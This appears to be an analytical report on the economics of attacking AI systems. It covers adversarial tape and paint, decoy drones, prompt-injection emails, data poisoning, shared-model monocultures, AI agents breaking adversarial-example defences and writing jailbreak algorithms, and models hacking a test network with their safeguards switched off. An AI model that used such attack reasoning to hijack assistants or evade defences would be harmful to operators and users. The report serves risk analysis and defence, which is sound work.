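| Backdoor through web text | Pages that a developer will collect | What the developer collects and filters out | Every user of the model | Long, if it requires new training | Hard | Only after the model's release |
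| Ordinary intrusion, as at Binance | A computer or account inside the company | The company's staff and systems | Whatever the stolen accounts can open | Nearly four hours to stop the transfers | Moderate, and the FBI blamed a group | Yes, immediately |

The difficulty of attribution varies more than Kunertova's warning about deniability suggests. Someone who hides a truck with paint also marks it as their own, so the defender knows who is responsible. Attribution is harder when the attacker can leave a sign beside a road and walk away. In an ordinary intrusion, investigators can often follow stolen money or compare the malware with earlier attacks, but tape from a hardware shop gives them much less evidence.

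Shared software increases the reach of an attack. Comiter warned of "monocultures", in which many companies use the same model and one successful attack works on all of them. Sharing a model also speeds up the defence, because a single update can protect every customer. If each company builds its own model, an attack spreads less easily, but every company has to find and fix the problem itself.

Attacks on commercial products have the advantage in the last column of the table. Anyone can buy access to an AI assistant, try a prompt injection on their own account and improve it until it works. A Russian soldier using paint to fool a Ukrainian drone's detector can't test and refine the paint on that detector in the same way. Kunertova advises NATO to keep its most sensitive AI a "black box" to adversaries. This would stop them from rehearsing on the system itself, though they could still practise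 on a substitute.

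## What the attacks cost and whether cheap ones favour the attacker

Comiter thought it hard to argue with the return on $1.50 worth of tape, but the attacker also has to design the pattern, go to the sign and risk arrest. The effort is wasted if the pattern fails or the carmaker soon fixes the flaw. A simple model combines these costs. The attacker's average net gain from one use of an attack is

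$$G = pB - m - \frac{F}{n}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the attack works, *B* is what a success is worth to the attacker, and *m* is the cost of each use. *F* is the one-off cost of developing the attack, and *n* is the number of times the attacker can use it before the defender adapts.

An attack on an AI system is worthwhile only if its *G* is both positive and higher than that of the attacker's best alternative use of the same time and money. For someone hiding a vehicle, that alternative is often ordinary concealment, which requires no knowledge of the enemy's model.

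### Tape on a sign

Apart from the $1.50 for tape, all the numbers in this example are assumed. A saboteur wants cars to drive past stop signs, and would pay $1,000 for each day a sign misleads them. Each sign takes an hour's work, worth $30. It also carries a 1% risk of an arrest that would cost the saboteur $20,000, which adds an expected $200. The cost of each use, *m*, is then $231.50 if the saboteur tapes the sign and $230 if they take it down.

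Someone removes the tape after ten days, while the city replaces a missing sign after one day. With a 1% risk of arrest per sign, the saboteur tampers with 100 signs on average before being caught, so *n* is 100.

| Method | *p* | *B* | *m* | *F* | *F/n* | Net gain per sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape designed on a public model and never tested on a car | 5% | $10,000 | $231.50 | $5,000 | $50 | $218.50 |
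| Tape tested on a car that is common in the city | 30% | $10,000 | $231.50 | $50,000 | $500 | $2,268.50 |
| Taking the sign down | 90% | $1,000 | $230 | $0 | $0 | $670 |

The untested tape yields a small gain, but the saboteur would gain more by taking the sign down. The tape's 5% chance of success is close to what Wang and colleagues found on real cars, where 2 of 30 combinations worked. Testing the tape on a car makes it the best of the three methods, even though development costs ten times as much. The tape itself accounts for 0.2% of the $731.50 spent on each sign.

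This advantage is easily lost. If a software update stops the attack after 20 signs, the development cost rises to $2,500 per sign and the net gain falls to $268.50. If passers-by notice the tape after four days instead of ten, the net gain falls to $468.50. In both cases, taking the sign down is again the better choice.

### Paint on a truck

An army that paints its own trucks doesn't risk arrest, and stripes cost almost nothing to develop. Suppose that a truck and its cargo are worth $100,000 and that painting it costs $300. These numbers are assumed too. The stripes may save some trucks by confusing a detector and cost others by catching a human operator's eye, so *p* is the difference between the two chances. The paint pays for itself if

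$$p > \frac{300}{100{,}000} = 0.3\%$$

The army therefore gains if the stripes save, on balance, one truck in 333. If they save 2% of trucks, the net gain is $1,700 per truck, and if they cause the loss of an extra 2%, the net loss is $2,300 per truck. Because the break-even threshold is so low, Russian units had good reason to try the paint on a guess, so their use of it is weak evidence that it works.

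Paint can also be useful without being more effective than the alternatives, because a striped truck can still travel with an escort. But a roof has room for either a computed pattern or a plain sheet, so the pattern is only worth using if it works better than the sheet. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the effect of a plain object.

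Suppose this result carries over fully to real trucks, and that a drone's detector examines one truck in ten. The pattern then saves at most 0.26% of the trucks, which is worth $260 per truck. If it costs $50,000 to develop and is used on 100 trucks before the enemy retrains its detector, development alone costs $500 per truck, so the plain sheet is the better buy.

### Decoy drones against interceptors

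Decoy drones are a form of deception with published prices. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed decoys into Ukraine alongside its armed drones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) identifies the two main types as the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a device that reflects radar strongly, which makes them look enough like an armed Shahed on radar that air defence crews treat them as a threat. According to media reports, about half the drones in these swarms are decoys.

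Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. Ukraine has since developed cheaper interceptors, including the $2,500 Sting drone. Maurin, who served at a command post in the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in showing that they are cost-effective.

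The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to answer an attack divided by what the attacker spent on it. The figures in the table are calculated on the assumption that a decoy costs the full $10,000 and that the defender fires one interceptor at it. The two missile prices are examples within Maurin's range.

| Interceptor | Price | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper Western missile | $500,000 | 50 |
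| Expensive Western missile | $3 million | 300 |
| Sting drone | $2,500 | 0.25 |

With missiles, the defender spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker. With the Sting, the defender spends a quarter as much as the attacker, and still spends less as long as it needs fewer than four Stings per decoy. If a decoy costs only $5,000, all three ratios double, but the Sting's is still below 1. The calculation leaves out the cost of the radars and crews that both kinds of interceptor need.

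The defender also has to decide whether to fire at a drone that may be a decoy. If half the drones are armed, firing is worthwhile when half the damage an armed drone would do exceeds the price of the interceptor. An armed drone would have to do more than $2 million in damage to justify firing a $1 million missile, but only more than $5,000 to justify using a $2,500 Sting. With Stings, the defender can afford to shoot at almost every drone and no longer needs to tell decoys from armed drones.

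A decoy can be worth sending even when it costs more than the interceptor. Maurin judges a deception by whether it gives his side freedom of action, as well as by how much it makes the enemy spend. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call from the command post, pretending to be in a trench when the Ukrainians didn't know who held it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner. The Ukrainians learned who held the trench from a call that cost nothing.

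### What carries over to AI

The decoy prices don't show that anyone has deceived an AI system. A Luneburg lens sends a real signal back to the radar, and that signal can mislead a human crew as easily as a program. Maurin wants armies to aim decoys at automated classifiers too, but he says he is proposing this effect and has not observed it. He expects a decoy to be most likely to work when a classifier first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake.

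Each additional decoy requires the defender to use another interceptor, but a pattern that hides trucks from the defender's model requires it to retrain the model only once, however many trucks have the pattern. If retraining costs $30,000 and painting costs $300 per truck (both assumed), the cost-exchange ratio is 10 when the attacker paints ten trucks and 0.1 when it paints a thousand. Hiding a large fleet this way can therefore cost the attacker more than the defender, though these figures leave out the harm to the defender from whatever the trucks deliver before the new model is ready.

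Patterns that cause false detections are more like decoys, because each false alarm uses up some of the defender's resources. If a false alarm triggers a missile launch, the defender is back to cost ratios of 50 or more. If it only takes a few seconds of a reviewer's time, the attacker needs a huge number of false alarms to do much damage. Ukraine improved its ratio by making each response cheaper, without having to recognise decoys any better. The operator of an AI system can do the same by putting a cheap check before an expensive response.

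### Risk of arrest and time to adapt

Repeating a physical attack increases the attacker's chance of being caught. If the risk of arrest is 1% per sign, a saboteur who alters 100 signs has a 63% chance of being arrested at least once. The risk may be lower for someone who is only a nuisance, since a man in Denver trapped Waymo's cars about 30 times without being charged.

Emailing malicious instructions to AI assistants costs almost nothing per email, even from another country. Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 to find wording that works on 0.5% of assistants. Each hijacked assistant then costs $400 if the attacker sends 10,000 emails before the provider fixes the flaw, and $4 if the attacker sends a million. Putting tape on signs can't become cheap in this way, because somebody has to walk to every sign. Poisoning can also be cheap to attempt, since a share of an image dataset cost $60.

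How many times an attack can be used depends on how soon the defender notices it and how quickly they can respond. Zhang and colleagues point to the Second World War, when both sides kept finding ways to defeat each other's radio and radar. The advantage went to the side that was faster to recognise that a device no longer worked, withdraw it and issue a replacement. For AI, they estimate that developing a patch or new tactics takes days to weeks, and training personnel takes weeks. They consider it "often trivial" to update a model against a specific attack once the defender has detected it.

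Most of the uncertainty is therefore in how long an attack goes undetected. For example, an attacker might spend $50,000 developing an attack and use it five times a day against a defender who needs ten days to respond after noticing it. If the defender notices after two days, the attacker gets 60 uses at a development cost of about $833 each. If the defender takes 90 days to notice, the attacker gets 500 uses at $100 each. This favours attacks that leave no obvious trace, such as making a detector miss a truck, over those that cause a crash or stop a car.

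### When many products share one model

The monocultures that Comiter warned of, in which many organisations rely on the same model, let an attacker spread the cost of developing one attack over many targets. In 2019, he observed that carmakers were mostly building their own systems, while many companies bought content filters and image recognition from outside providers. He acknowledged that a specialised provider may protect its model better than each customer could, because it can spend more.

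When companies use the same model, the damage from an attack depends on whether they tell each other what they notice. Suppose 20 companies use the same model, and each has an independent 5% chance per day of noticing an attack. A single company would take 20 days on average to notice it. The first of the 20 would notice after about 1.6 days on average and could warn the others.

| What happens after the first company notices | Total days of exposure, one company | Total days of exposure, 20 companies | Multiplier |
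|---|---|---|---|
| The provider fixes the model for everyone at once | 20 | 31 | 1.6 |
| The provider needs another ten days | 30 | 231 | 7.7 |
| It protects only itself and tells nobody | 20 | 400 | 20 |

In the first row, the attacker has 20 times as many targets but does only 1.6 times as much damage. The real multiplier would usually be higher, because companies that buy the same model may tend to miss the same attacks. Victims may also have reasons to keep quiet, as the Binance case suggested of engineers who suspect a fake interview.

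### Tools that build the attack

Comiter predicted one-click tools that would run on an ordinary laptop or gaming computer. He imagined one app that would let an attacker load a stolen dataset, and another that would query an online image filter and produce altered pictures on demand.

Such a tool would bring *F* close to zero for everyone except the person who wrote it. For tested tape on stop signs, this would raise the net gain by 22%, from $2,268.50 to $2,768.50, because the other costs and the chance of success would stay the same. The effect would be much larger for pictures that an attacker uploads to a website, where development is almost the only cost.

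A fixed tool fails on a system its author didn't plan for, but an AI agent might be able to study the system and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures this ability using 75 defences meant to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples. Of these, 51 are researchers' own code or reimplementations of it, and 24 are tidy versions written as exercises for a course. For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures within a set limit so that the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

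In this first version, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on real research code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences. Most of its failures came in the programming, before the attack itself. It got 31 of the defences running in the required form and could compute a usable gradient for 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow programming library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

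The attempts were cheap, at $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences, so each success cost roughly $4. The updated *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 Claude Opus 4 had broken 30% of the real defences by itself, and a combination of agents had broken 37% of them and 87% of the exercises.

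No scores for 2026 models appear to be public. The latest model on the benchmark's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier models got stuck on programming, which newer models do much better, so 37% is very likely far below what current models could achieve.

*The Attacker Moves Second* describes how simple algorithms came to break the defences of image models far more reliably than any person could by hand. With language models, expert humans were still finding attacks in October 2025 where automated methods failed. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents, working without human help, have since devised algorithms for jailbreaks and prompt injection that outperform more than 30 existing ones. The paper compared these only with other algorithms, so it doesn't show that the agents beat human experts.

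Both AI results are for white-box attacks, so an agent that can write an attack for a few dollars still needs a copy of the target model or a good substitute. It also can't check whether a printed pattern works in rain and through a dirty windscreen. Developers can run the same agents on their own defences to find weaknesses before release, but finding a weakness is cheaper than building a model without it.

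### The falling price of ordinary hacking

AI is also making break-ins cheaper, and for many attackers a break-in is the best alternative to attacking an AI system. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest test network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in its earlier tests, AISI had not planted any route into the network.

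Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

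| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The cost fell by 61% from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the models' public versions. The network had automatic protection against malware, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' defences against stolen credentials was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

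The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. The $168 therefore covers only the model's usage in a favourable test, and an intruder would also face the cost of getting around the safeguards and avoiding a real network's defenders. But AISI noted that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

BNN Bloomberg's *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the cost of a real criminal campaign from the same autumn. A Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars to break into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could watch the campaign because the hacker had left the control software exposed on the internet. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

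The agents had tried more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops, at about $50 per successful break-in (Colliander, 2026, *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, "Hacker had AI agents break into over 100 companies"). Researchers put the total cost at about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). In the model's terms, *m* was about $4 per site and *p* about 8%. The software was free and there was no development to pay for, so the hacker came out ahead if access to each breached site was worth more than $50 on average.

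An attacker has to weigh the cost of attacking a company's AI assistant against prices like these. If an ordinary break-in would reach the same files, spending $20,000 to find a prompt injection makes sense only if it works on many victims or gets past defences that stop the break-in. A truck driver on the road to Crimea can't cheaply hack the drone overhead, so the driver has to compare a $300 coat of paint with escorts and other camouflage instead. The paint can be worth trying even if it rarely works.
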